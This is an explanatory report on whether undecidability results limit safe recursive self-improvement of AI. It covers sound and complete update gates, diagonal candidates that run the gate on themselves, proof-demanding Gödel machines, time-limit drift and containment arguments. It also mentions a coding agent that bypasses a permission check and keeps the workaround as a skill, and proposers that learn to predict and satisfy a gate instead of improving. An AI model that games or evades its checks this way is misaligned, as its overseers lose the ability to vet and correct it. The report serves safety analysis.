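# Impossibility theorems and engineering costs in claims about safe self-improving AI

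## Background: self-improving systems, formal limits and three kinds of claim

A self-improving AI system helps produce a better version of itself. It may rewrite its own code, adjust its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training sets), or build the system that replaces it. Each change is called a self-modification, or update. Researchers call the repeated process recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, traces the idea back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Whether anyone can run the process safely is partly an engineering question and partly a mathematical one, because some well-known theorems limit what any program can determine about other programs. People draw conclusions of very different strength from those theorems.

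### The self-improvement loop

In the simplest self-improvement loop, the current system, $p$, proposes a changed version of itself, $q$. A gate, the procedure that accepts or rejects updates, examines $q$. If the gate accepts, $q$ replaces $p$ and makes the next proposal. If it rejects, $p$ stays in place and can try again. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) models this loop formally, treating the gate as a program that must always reach a decision. In practice, the gate might be a suite of tests, an automated reviewer, or a reward model (a model that scores another model's work).

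A bad decision at the gate can affect later rounds. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that accidentally finds a way around a permission check. If the agent doesn't keep the workaround, the damage ends there. If the workaround earns a high task score and the agent stores it as a reusable skill, later workflows will use it, and a model trained on those workflows may learn it. A gate that scores only finished tasks would not prevent this.

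By late 2026 the leading AI laboratories relied on their own systems for much of the work of building the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* credits its model Claude with more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, on Anthropic's own index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimates in the second of its two reports titled *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. METR, an independent research organisation, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and found benchmark scores rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to The Indian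 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning for this figure, so outsiders cannot check it. Agents are still much weaker at discovery than at execution. When Owen and Bye had agents look for a new training technique in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the best attempts achieved 15% of the gain from a recent technique that human researchers had devised.

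People and tests still decide what the laboratories adopt. In its first report, from September, OpenAI wrote that people set research priorities, judge results, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge, and no measured area of the company's research runs without people. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that in nearly all of them an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the outcomes. Conitzer worries, however, that people will go on approving steps they no longer understand because the AI argues that the steps are safe.

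### What an impossibility theorem establishes

The formal results at issue are impossibility theorems about gates that are programs. An impossibility theorem consists of a specification of something one might want, a list of assumptions, and a proof that nothing meets the specification under those assumptions.

File compression is a small example. No program can shorten every file and always restore the original exactly. There are $2^n$ files of $n$ bits but only $2^n - 1$ files with fewer than $n$ bits, so at least two originals would compress to the same file, and the program could not restore both. Compression software still works well because it does not have to shorten every file. It shortens most of the files people keep and slightly lengthens some others. The designers of JPEG gave up exact restoration instead. The theorem holds however fast computers become, but it is almost no help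 in working out how much storage a photo archive needs.

The theorems about self-improvement have the same structure, but they concern programs instead of files. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow without judgement, such as the steps of long division. A machine following such a list may never finish. For example, if the instructions are "subtract 2 until you reach exactly 0, then stop", a machine that starts from 6 stops after three subtractions, but one that starts from 7 passes from 1 to −1 and goes on forever.

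The halting problem is to find an algorithm that takes any program and any input and always correctly determines whether the program eventually stops. For example, one can easily write a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. A halting algorithm would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, just by inspecting that program.

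Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose there were such an algorithm, $H$. We could then write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program $x$ and uses $H$ to check whether $x$ stops when given its own text as input. $D$ loops forever if $H$ answers "stops", and stops if $H$ answers "runs forever". When $D$ is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever $H$ answers about it. $H$ is therefore wrong about $D$, so $H$ cannot exist.

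A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no algorithm halts with the right answer on every input. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program stops on a given input, is an example. Undecidability applies to a question asked about infinitely many inputs, not to a single instance of it. For one program and one input, either the algorithm that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. An algorithm can also answer an undecidable question in some cases. Running a program will confirm that it stops if it does, but will never give an answer if it doesn't.

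In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem covers properties of behaviour, which two programs must share if they always give the same outputs on the same inputs. The property must also be non-trivial, meaning that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. It is therefore undecidable whether a program returns the square of every number it receives, or whether it ever prints a certain forbidden word on any input, which already looks much like a safety requirement. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program's text contains the word *if*, since that depends on how the program was written, and a simple search can answer it.

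### Sound and complete gates

To apply this to the loop one has to say what a good update is. Moser and colleagues write $J(p)$ for the true quality of system $p$, and they allow for the possibility that no program can compute $J$. An update from $p$ to $q$ is good if $J(q) > J(p)$ and bad otherwise, so a change that makes no difference counts as bad. Let $V(p,q) = 1$ mean that the gate accepts. The gate is sound if it never accepts a bad update, and complete if it never rejects a good one. For all $p$ and $q$:

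$$\text{sound:}\quad V(p,q) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; J(q) > J(p)$$

$$\text{complete:}\quad J(q) > J(p) \;\Rightarrow\; V(p,q) = 1$$

Suppose ten proposals arrive, four good and six bad, and the gate accepts three of the good ones and rejects the rest. On those ten proposals, the gate is sound but not complete. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. Soundness ensures safety only to the extent that $J$ measures what matters for safety. If $J$ measures only speed, a sound gate can accept a fast but dangerous successor.

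If $p is fixed and $J$ depends only on a program's behaviour, then "better than $p$" is a property of the behaviour of $q$. This property is non-trivial if some program beats $p$, in which case Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide it for every $q$. A gate that is a program and always reaches a decision therefore cannot be both sound and complete, a result that Moser and colleagues call close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. If such a gate is sound, it rejects at least one program that would be a good update.

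### Three readings of "safe self-improvement costs capability"

That result easily leads to the claim that "safe self-improvement costs capability", which can mean three different things, each needing its own kind of support.

A claim can assert an in-principle impossibility, backed by a proof that nothing can meet a stated specification, whatever the resources. Whether such a proof exists depends on the specification. One exists for a gate that is a program, always decides, and is sound and complete for all pairs of programs, but Rice's theorem does not prove that a system cannot improve itself and remain safe. Even where the proof holds, the only capability it shows to be lost may be a single good update that no one would ever have proposed.

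The sentence can also assert an asymptotic trade-off, a proved relation between two goods as the number of steps or the size of the problem grows without bound. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) frames the problem this way. At step $n$ the gate accepts an unsafe update with probability $\delta_n$ and a safe, beneficial one with probability $\mathrm{TPR}_n$, its true positive rate. The paper's two conditions are

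$$\sum_n \delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_n \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

The first condition keeps total risk finite, and so leaves some chance of never accepting an unsafe update. The second ensures that improvements never stop. A constant error rate of 1% violates the first condition because the sum of the error rates grows without limit, reaching 1 after 100 steps and 10 after 1,000. An error rate of $1/(100n^2)$ at step $n$ satisfies it, since the total stays below 0.017 however long the process runs. If some class of gates cannot meet both conditions, that limits the class over an endless run but may not matter much over a short one. For example, a gate that accepts 90% of good updates for 10,000 steps and none afterwards fails the second condition, but it may have let through about 9,000 improvements before it stops.

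The third meaning is an alignment tax, which is the capability, compute, money or time a developer gives up by building a safe system instead of the best unsafe alternative. The tax is contingent when it depends on present methods and could change with better ones. Code review is an example. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as its staff pushed more code. A laboratory that skipped review would move faster, at least until the resulting bugs slowed it down, so part of the delay is an alignment tax. The size of that part depends on the tools. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The tax would fall with a better reviewer and rise if the code became harder to understand. No theorem determines its size, so researchers have to measure it.

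### The conflation

Much of the confusion about safe self-improvement comes from switching between these meanings without saying so. The most common mistake, which this report calls the conflation, is to treat a proof that no method works in every case as a finding about feasibility or cost in actual cases. People who make it start from the premise that every gate errs on some possible update, and conclude that gates will err on the updates a laboratory actually meets, or will avoid error only at ruinous cost.

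The conclusion does not follow, because the premise does not specify which update causes the error, how often similar updates occur, or how much a laboratory would lose by refusing it. No single update is misjudged by every possible gate, since either a gate that accepts everything or one that rejects everything will judge it correctly. Deriving a practical forecast from the theorem requires further premises, some of which may well be true. For instance, Moser and colleagues point out that a system that can anticipate its gate can learn to satisfy the gate instead of improving. That would make hard cases far more common than they would be by chance, but it is a claim about particular systems and how they search, and it needs separate evidence.

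The two claims can appear close together, as they do in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper lists Rice's theorem as an obstacle to self-improvement, alongside Löb's theorem, which limits what a consistent formal system can prove about its own reliability. It then concludes that such constraints bound recursive self-improvement "without precluding its existence". The paper does not conflate the two claims, but a reader who remembers the obstacles and forgets the conclusion does.

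The readings call for different decisions. Someone who believes that safe self-improvement is impossible in principle has reason to abandon the goal, or at least to change the specification. Someone who believes in an asymptotic trade-off should ask how many updates the system will ever undergo. If safety requires extra engineering that could be reduced, a contingent tax, the sensible responses are to do that work or fund research to reduce it, but a laboratory that mistakes the tax for an impossibility may do neither. The reverse mistake is to budget too little for safe self-improvement because no theorem forbids it. OpenAI wrote in September that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to aligned, full recursive self-improvement. That leaves open whether a method will be found and how much engineering it would take.

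## What undecidability proves about checking self-modifications

Rice's theorem already implies that no gate that is a program and always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete. Moser and colleagues prove this differently, by constructing for each such gate a specific update that it gets wrong. Having a specific update lets readers see which assumptions the result needs, what the error's consequences are, and which restrictions restore the guarantee.

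In their model, an agent is any program a computer can run, such as saved weights together with the code that uses them. A program is a string of bits, so another program can take it as input. As before, $V(p,q)$ is the gate's decision on whether to replace the current agent $p$ with a candidate $q$.

For their proof, Moser and colleagues choose a true score $J$ that looks easy to compute. An agent scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops with the output 1, and it scores 0 otherwise. Yet no program can compute this score for every agent. The test has no deadline, so an agent $p$ that is still running after a year may stop with the output 1 at the next step, or it may never do so.

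### A candidate that runs the gate on itself

Take any gate $V$ that always decides, and let the current agent $p$ be a program that outputs 0 at once, so that $J(p) = 0$. An update from $p$ to $q$ is then good exactly when $q$ outputs 1. Now write a candidate $q$ that does the following on input 0:

1. It reconstructs its own text.
2. It runs $V(p,q)$ to find out whether the gate accepts the update from $p$ to $q$.
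3. It outputs 0 if the gate accepts, and 1 if the gate rejects.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that the first step is possible in every general-purpose programming language. Programmers have long written programs that print their own source code, and $q$ builds its text in the same way but passes it to $V$ instead of printing it. The second step always finishes because $V$ always halts.

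If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and scores no better than $p$, so the gate has accepted a bad update and is not sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is better than $p$, so the gate has rejected a good update and is not complete. The gate must either accept or reject $q$, so it cannot be both sound and complete, which is Theorem 1. The proof is a diagonal construction like Turing's, in which a program does the opposite of what a checker concludes about it.

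Suppose the gate runs each candidate for 1,000 steps and accepts if the candidate has output 1 by then. The matching $q$ starts by running this gate on $q$ itself. The gate simulates 1,000 steps of $q$, during which the simulated $q$ is still running the gate and has output nothing. The gate rejects, and $q$ then outputs 1. A limit of a million steps would fail in the same way on a slightly different $q$. With no limit, the gate would run $q$, which would run the gate, and so on without end, so the gate would never decide.

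The rejected $q$ behaves exactly like a one-line program that outputs 1, which the 1,000-step gate accepts. A laboratory that wanted this behaviour could use the one-line program instead, so it would lose nothing by the rejection. Theorem 1 proves that every gate misjudges some candidate, but the proof does not show how much the misjudgement matters.

The argument works for many other scores. $J$ must depend only on behaviour, and some possible behaviour must score higher than another. (If all agents scored the same, no update would be good, and a gate that rejected everything would be both sound and complete.) Expected reward in a simulated environment and success rate on a benchmark both meet these conditions. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that no computable procedure, even one run by the agent itself, can soundly and completely certify that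 an agent is an artificial general intelligence.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers a fixed rule that turns each system into its successor, and asks whether an algorithm can determine, for every system, whether that step will leave its safety status unchanged. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can, provided that systems that behave alike have successors that behave alike, and that the rule makes some safe systems unsafe but leaves the status of some other systems unchanged. The paper also concludes that no algorithm can settle the question even for systems already known to be safe, but this does not follow. In the paper's own example, a system is safe if it answers every input, and every system's successor answers only input 0. Every safe system therefore has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm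 that always prints "unsafe" is right about all of them.

### Searching for one good update

A laboratory could use a search procedure instead of judging every possible update. The procedure takes a list of proposed updates and returns one that improves on the current agent, or reports that it found none. The list comes from a generator, a program that outputs proposals one after another, possibly without end. The procedure is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement, and weakly complete if it always returns a proposal when the list contains an improvement. It may read the generator's code, and it can miss any number of improvements as long as it returns one.

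Theorem 2 shows that no search procedure that always halts has both properties for every generator. The proof moves the self-reference into the generator. The generator first proposes a candidate $q$, then proposes only the current agent $p$, which again has a score of 0. The candidate runs the search procedure on this generator and outputs 0 if the procedure picks $q$, and 1 otherwise.

If the procedure picks $q$, then $q$ outputs 0, so the procedure has returned a bad update. If it doesn't pick $q$, then $q$ outputs 1, so the list contains an improvement and the procedure has to return something. But the only other item on the list is $p$, which is not an improvement on itself.

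The proof requires the procedure to return only programs that the generator has proposed. Otherwise, the procedure could ignore the list and return a ready-made program that outputs 1, which would beat this particular $p$. The restriction is reasonable because a real gate chooses among the updates it receives and does not write its own. Rice's theorem doesn't cover this task of choosing among proposed programs, because it concerns verdicts on single programs.

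### Random, hidden and stateful gates

Theorem 1 also rules out a gate that flips coins, provided the gate halts however the coins fall, accepts every good update with probability at least 2/3, and accepts every bad one with probability at most 1/3. Randomness is an obvious defence against the candidate $q$, which defeats a gate by finding out what the gate will decide. However, because the gate always halts, there are only finitely many sequences of flips for a given pair of agents, and an ordinary program can try them all to calculate the probability that the gate accepts. If the gate flips three coins and accepts on six of the eight sequences, that probability is 75%. A program that accepts when the probability is at least one half would be a sound and complete gate with no randomness, which contradicts Theorem 1.

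Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that checks programs written by an AI assistant. The paper obtains the same result even for randomized gatekeepers that sometimes fail to halt, provided they answer correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every program. The requirement to cover every program is essential, and neither proof rules out a randomized gatekeeper that is almost always right about the updates people actually submit.

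Hiding the gate's code protects against a proposer that cannot see or query the gate, because that proposer cannot write the candidate that defeats it. The candidate still exists, so the statement "this gate is right about every update" remains false. The protection also wears off. Moser and colleagues point out that a proposer can learn to predict a gate from its past decisions, from its comments, or by submitting trial updates.

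A gate may also keep a memory, so that its answer depends on earlier inputs. Theorem 1 still applies, because at any moment the gate with its current memory is an ordinary gate. Changing the memory changes which candidate defeats the gate.

Undecidability also applies when the work is divided among several agents, such as one that proposes changes, one that reviews them and one that runs the tests, because a single program can simulate all of them and the messages between them. The same diagonal construction works as long as replacing the proposer can change the whole system's score.

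### What a time limit restores

Moser and colleagues recover the guarantee by limiting how long the test can run. The time-limited score $J_T(p)$ is 1 if $p$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. They also fix the number of proposals at $B$ and let the generator take at most $T_E$ steps on each.

The search procedure can then run the current agent for up to $T$ steps to find its score. It allows the generator $T_E$ steps for each proposal, skips any proposal that does not arrive in time, runs each of the others for up to $T$ steps, and returns the first one that scores higher than the current agent. Every stage has a limit, so the procedure always halts. Whatever it returns is an improvement as measured by $J_T$. If all $B$ proposals arrive in time and at least one is an improvement by that measure, the procedure will return one. This is Theorem 3. With 1,000 proposals and both limits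 set to a million steps, the search takes at most about two billion simulated steps.

The limits can vary with the agent, provided the procedure can compute them before it starts. The paper comes with a computer-checked version of all three theorems in the proof language Lean, so any dispute about them is likely to be about the assumptions rather than the logic.

The gate with the 1,000-step limit shows why the self-referring candidate $q$ no longer works. The gate was wrong to reject $q$ under the true score $J$, by which $q$ was a good update, but the rejection is correct under $J_{1000}$, because $q$ has output nothing after 1,000 steps and so scores 0. A self-referring candidate fails against the search procedure for the same reason. The procedure simulates candidates for up to $T$ steps, so it takes more than $T$ steps itself, and a candidate that runs the whole procedure will not finish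 within $T$ steps.

For an agent that acts in an environment, a deadline alone does not guarantee that a program can calculate the expected reward exactly. Moser and colleagues make this calculation possible by assuming a fixed number of moves, finite sets of actions and observations, a cap on the agent's computation at each move, and probabilities and rewards that are known fractions. If the values can be arbitrary computable real numbers, a program can approximate two scores to any precision but may never be able to determine whether they are equal. Even then, a gate can require updates to lead by more than a fixed margin.

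Limiting the check to a fixed number of steps does not make it fast. Pérez-Acle considers whether a program performs a forbidden operation within $T$ steps. For any checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker answers well before step $T$, the program has time to make the answer false. A checker that is right about every program must therefore spend roughly $T$ steps on this one, even though the program's text grows only as fast as the number of digits in $T$. In the worst case, checking what a system will do in a year of running takes about a year of computing on similar hardware.

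Pérez-Acle also ran the construction against eight checkers, with deadlines from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full period was always right. The other seven included one that stopped halfway and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation. Each of the seven was wrong at every deadline about the program built to defeat it. A faster check has to make mistakes or decline to answer on some programs, which is often acceptable in practice.

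The gap between $J_T$ and $J$ also depends on the programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions, and 1.6% of them were unsafe, meaning they performed the forbidden operation at some point. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Because the programs were random, these percentages are weak evidence about updates from a capable AI system. Someone who wants an unsafe program to pass a test of a given length can make it count down until the test is over before it acts.

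For other requirements, a longer test may never remove the error. Pérez-Acle's confidentiality rule requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. Some random programs obeyed the rule but printed the same endless sequence faster with one secret than with the other. At any deadline the two outputs had different lengths, so the test wrongly rejected these programs. For every deadline from 64 to 4,096 steps, the share of compliant programs it rejected stayed between 0.03% and 0.37%, depending on program length.

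### Gates that demand a proof

A gate can also keep the true score but give up completeness. It accepts an update only if a mechanical checker confirms an accompanying proof that $J(q) > J(p)$. Checking a finite proof takes finite time, so the gate always returns an answer. If the rules and axioms of the proof system are correct, the gate is sound.

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that starts with two parts, an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that counts the cost of computing time. It looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

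$$u(\text{switch to the replacement now}) > u(\text{keep the present program}).$$

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the replacement, which may rewrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes everything the present program might still achieve by continuing to run, including by searching for better replacements. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than continuing the search. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly, so consistency alone does not make the check sound in practice.

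Some of the proofs are easy. Suppose that pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward, but the initial problem solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns none. A short proof then shows that stopping the set-up to press the lever has higher utility. The machine doesn't need to know the exact utility of either option, only which is higher. Showing that the rewriting takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime may be enough, for example, to justify doubling the speed of a subroutine. Both examples are theoretical, and in 2006 *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* stated that practical implementations did "not yet exist".

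Schmidhuber acknowledges that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. Moser and colleagues show that there are infinitely many such improvements for the score in Theorem 1. A program could list every pair of agents that a proof-demanding gate would ever accept by working through all possible proofs in order, but no program can list every pair in which $q$ really is better than $p$. Suppose $q$ is a fixed agent that outputs 1, so that the update is good exactly when $p$ never outputs 1. If a program could list every such $p$, we could decide whether any given $p$ ever outputs 1 by running it until it either did so or appeared on the list, which would solve a version of the halting problem.

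The gate's list must therefore leave out infinitely many good updates. If it left out only finitely many, someone could add them by hand and obtain the complete list that cannot exist.

The difficulty in this case is proving what the current agent scores. Suppose the current agent $p$ searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and outputs 1 if it finds one. Replacing $p$ with a program that simply outputs 1 is an improvement only if the conjecture is true, so a gate that demands a proof can't accept the update until someone proves the conjecture. This difficulty disappears if the current agent provably scores 0, because any better candidate outputs 1 after some number of steps, and a record of those steps proves the improvement. Under this score, a laboratory that starts from such an agent can demand proofs without losing any good updates.

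A finite record of a candidate program's run can prove that it has performed a forbidden operation, but not that it never will. Pérez-Acle gives an explicit example of a safe program that a sound gate cannot accept. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the gate would accept, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a proof existed, the program would be unsafe and the gate would not be sound. A sound gate therefore accepts no such proof, and the program searches forever without doing anything forbidden. The program is longer than the gate's own checker by a fixed amount, which was between 938 and 949 characters in tests with four simple checkers.

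A laboratory cannot infer how many useful updates a gate will miss from the fact that it misses infinitely many good ones. Infinitely many whole numbers are multiples of a billion, yet such multiples are rare among whole numbers. Pérez-Acle tried sound checks on all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language. The checks settled whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases and were never wrong. Cruder rules do worse as programs become more complicated. In an exhaustive count of small finite machines, a rule that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere let through 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Neither population resembles the updates that a laboratory considers, so the share of useful updates that a gate requiring proof would reject remains unknown.

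Schmidhuber argues that Rice's theorem matters little to a typical Gödel machine because the theorem concerns infinitely many inputs, while the machine deals with a limited number of events in its limited lifetime. This answers the objection from undecidability, but a practical objection remains. As Schmidhuber also says, the machine cannot benefit from an improvement unless it can prove the improvement useful with the time and memory it has.

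### Drift under a time-limited gate

Theorem 3 guarantees only that a single update improves the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues show what can go wrong over a sequence of updates. Suppose an agent faces four tasks. Its true score is the number of tasks on which it eventually outputs the right answer, and its time-limited score is the number on which it does so within $T$ steps. The gate accepts an update exactly when the time-limited score rises.

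The first agent, $p_0$, solves all four tasks but idles for $T+1$ steps before each answer, so it misses every deadline. Its successor, $p_1$, solves the first task immediately, solves the second and third slowly, and gets the fourth wrong. The next agent, $p_2$, solves the first two immediately and gets the other two wrong.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Time-limited score | True score |
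|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 4 |
| $p_1$ | fast | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| $p_2$ | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |

The gate correctly accepts both updates under the time-limited score, which rises from 0 to 1 to 2, but the true score falls from 4 to 3 to 2. Each update makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. The gate misses the second change because the time-limited score did not count that answer in the first place. With $2k$ tasks, the same pattern runs for $k$ rounds, and the agent loses half of its true score even though the gate records an improvement in every round.

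No program in this example runs the gate or refers to itself, and every program stops. The generator does not have to be adversarial or have any information about the gate. The example therefore applies to real systems in a way that the diagonal construction does not, since any laboratory that scores agents under a time limit meets the necessary conditions. It proves that drift can happen, but Moser and colleagues chose the agents to produce drift, so it does not show how often ordinary updates would trade slow successes for fast ones.

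Drift also has a partial remedy. Retesting the agents with a limit three times as long would count all the slow answers, and the drop from 4 to 3 would show up after the first update. Moser and colleagues recommend a short limit for routine decisions and an occasional test with a longer one. They leave open how fast drift can grow when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

Gumbau Mezquita constructs a similar failure from limited test coverage instead of limited time. At stage $t$ the test set contains the inputs from 0 to $t$, and the system handles exactly those inputs correctly. It therefore scores 100% at every stage but fails on every input outside the test set. Each update improves the system by letting it handle one more input, but a perfect score never means that it is safe. The example depends on the range of inputs the system handles growing exactly in step with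 the test set, and Gumbau Mezquita does not suggest that this is likely to happen by accident.

### What the theorems do not claim

Moser and colleagues present their model of the improvement loop as their contribution and claim no new techniques in computability theory, since the diagonal argument and the recursion theorem are classical. Theorems 1 and 2 rule out a single procedure that always halts and is both sound and complete (or weakly complete, for search) across all agents and all ways of generating proposals. Moser and colleagues are explicit that these are worst-case results, which do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur or that nobody can build a useful gate for a restricted setting.

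The theorems also do not show that any particular system is broken. Moser and colleagues discuss automated research pipelines in which one model proposes ideas and runs experiments while another reviews the results. These pipelines fit the theorems' formal model, but they have limited computing time and consider finitely many proposals, so they can have the guarantee of Theorem 3, though that guarantee is still weak to drift. The theorems place no limit on a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program in the required sense. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the automated loop.

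## From "no universal checker" to "no safe system"

Moser and colleagues claim only that no gate is right about every update. Other writers go further and conclude that nobody can make a sufficiently capable AI system safe. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They argue that total containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human, is impossible in principle. With the conclusion that popular accounts drew from it, the argument runs as follows:

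1. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it is safe.
2. A superintelligent or self-improving system can run any program.
3. So no algorithm can determine whether that system is safe.
4. So nobody can make that system safe.

Only the first claim is a theorem. The others depend on assumptions about how designers build the system, what counts as checking it, and what follows when no check is available.

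### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two functions. $\mathrm{Harm}(R,D)$ returns "true" if program $R$ would harm humans when run on input $D$, which can be as complicated as the state of the world. $\mathrm{Control}(R,D)$ blocks the run if $\mathrm{Harm}$ returns "true" and allows it otherwise. They assume, in containment's favor, that someone has already defined harm precisely.

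They then show that nobody can write $\mathrm{Harm}$. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$, and build a program called HaltHarm that does two things:

1. It runs $T$ on $I$.
2. It calls HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time to do so.

$T$ has no contact with the outside world, so it cannot harm anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if $T$ stops. An always-correct $\mathrm{Harm}$ would solve the halting problem, so no such function exists.

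The proof is correct, but a cautious reviewer could reject HaltHarm without knowing whether $T$ stops, because its last line is a call to HarmHumans. $\mathrm{Control}$ cannot do this because it has to be complete as well as sound, so it must allow every harmless program, including the versions of HaltHarm that never reach their last line. A laboratory that gave up completeness here would lose only programs that run forever and achieve nothing.

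Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions exist, but write that in the best case we must still accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is more pessimistic than the theorem requires. A checker can err by approving a harmful program or by rejecting a harmless one, and undecidability does not force it to make both kinds of error. If it approves a program only when given a proof that the program is safe, all its errors can be rejections of harmless programs.

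### Systems that can run any program

Alfonseca and colleagues get from a theorem about all programs to a conclusion about one system by assuming that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any other program. Its possible inputs include everything such a machine can run, and its language contains the operation HarmHumans.

This argument is partly correct. Undecidability can arise with one fixed system and many inputs, as well as with many systems. Suppose a system runs whatever program it receives and then calls HarmHumans. No algorithm can determine, for every input, whether this system will do harm. But we can see that the system is unsafe without such an algorithm.

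The ability to run any program isn't enough to produce the problem. Suppose a designer writes an interpreter, a program that carries out other programs one instruction at a time, and makes it skip every HarmHumans instruction. The interpreter can still perform every possible computation, but it never calls HarmHumans on any input. A reader can confirm this from the interpreter's own code, without examining the programs it will run. Real harm doesn't come as a single labelled instruction, so this trick would not make a capable AI system safe. But that is because harm is hard to define and detect, a problem treated as already solved in the argument.

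The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

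CSER also denies that a superintelligence has to run arbitrary subroutines. Designers could build it not to, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people can carry out any program by hand, but they choose which ones to carry out for reasons, and nobody concludes from this that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

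Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the suggestion that designers write only programs they can check. They answer that formal verification, which means proving that software meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They argue that a more limited system could not solve problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change.

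None of these features prevents a proof about a particular program. Engineers have verified an operating system written in a general-purpose language, and a proof that a sorting program works covers every list it could receive. Alfonseca and colleagues would need to show that every system capable of helping with epidemics is impossible to verify. They may be right that verifying any such system would be impractical, but their theorem doesn't address how much work verification would take.

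The move from "no algorithm can determine whether the system is safe" to "nobody can make it safe" is also invalid, because a system can be safe even if no general method can confirm it. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves note that nobody has proved that opening a smartphone app will not set off events that launch nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones every day with good reason to be confident. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle the question. CSER likewise accepts that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk. The two sides disagree less about the danger than about whether the halting problem is evidence for it.

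### Whether safety is the kind of property Rice's theorem covers

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) raises a different objection. Rice's theorem covers only properties of behaviour, which Fox calls semantic traits. A syntactic trait also depends on how a machine works. For example, having exactly ten internal states is a syntactic trait, and a program can check it by counting the states.

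Fox suspects that containment is syntactic. Two machines might always return the same harmless outputs, but one of them writes a secret to its memory during the calculation and then erases it. Anyone watching the memory could learn the secret, so only the other machine is contained. Moral behaviour may similarly depend on speed. If an autonomous bus has less than a second to avoid driving off a cliff, a machine that reaches the right answer later is no use. If safety depends on memory use or speed, Rice's theorem alone cannot show that it is undecidable.

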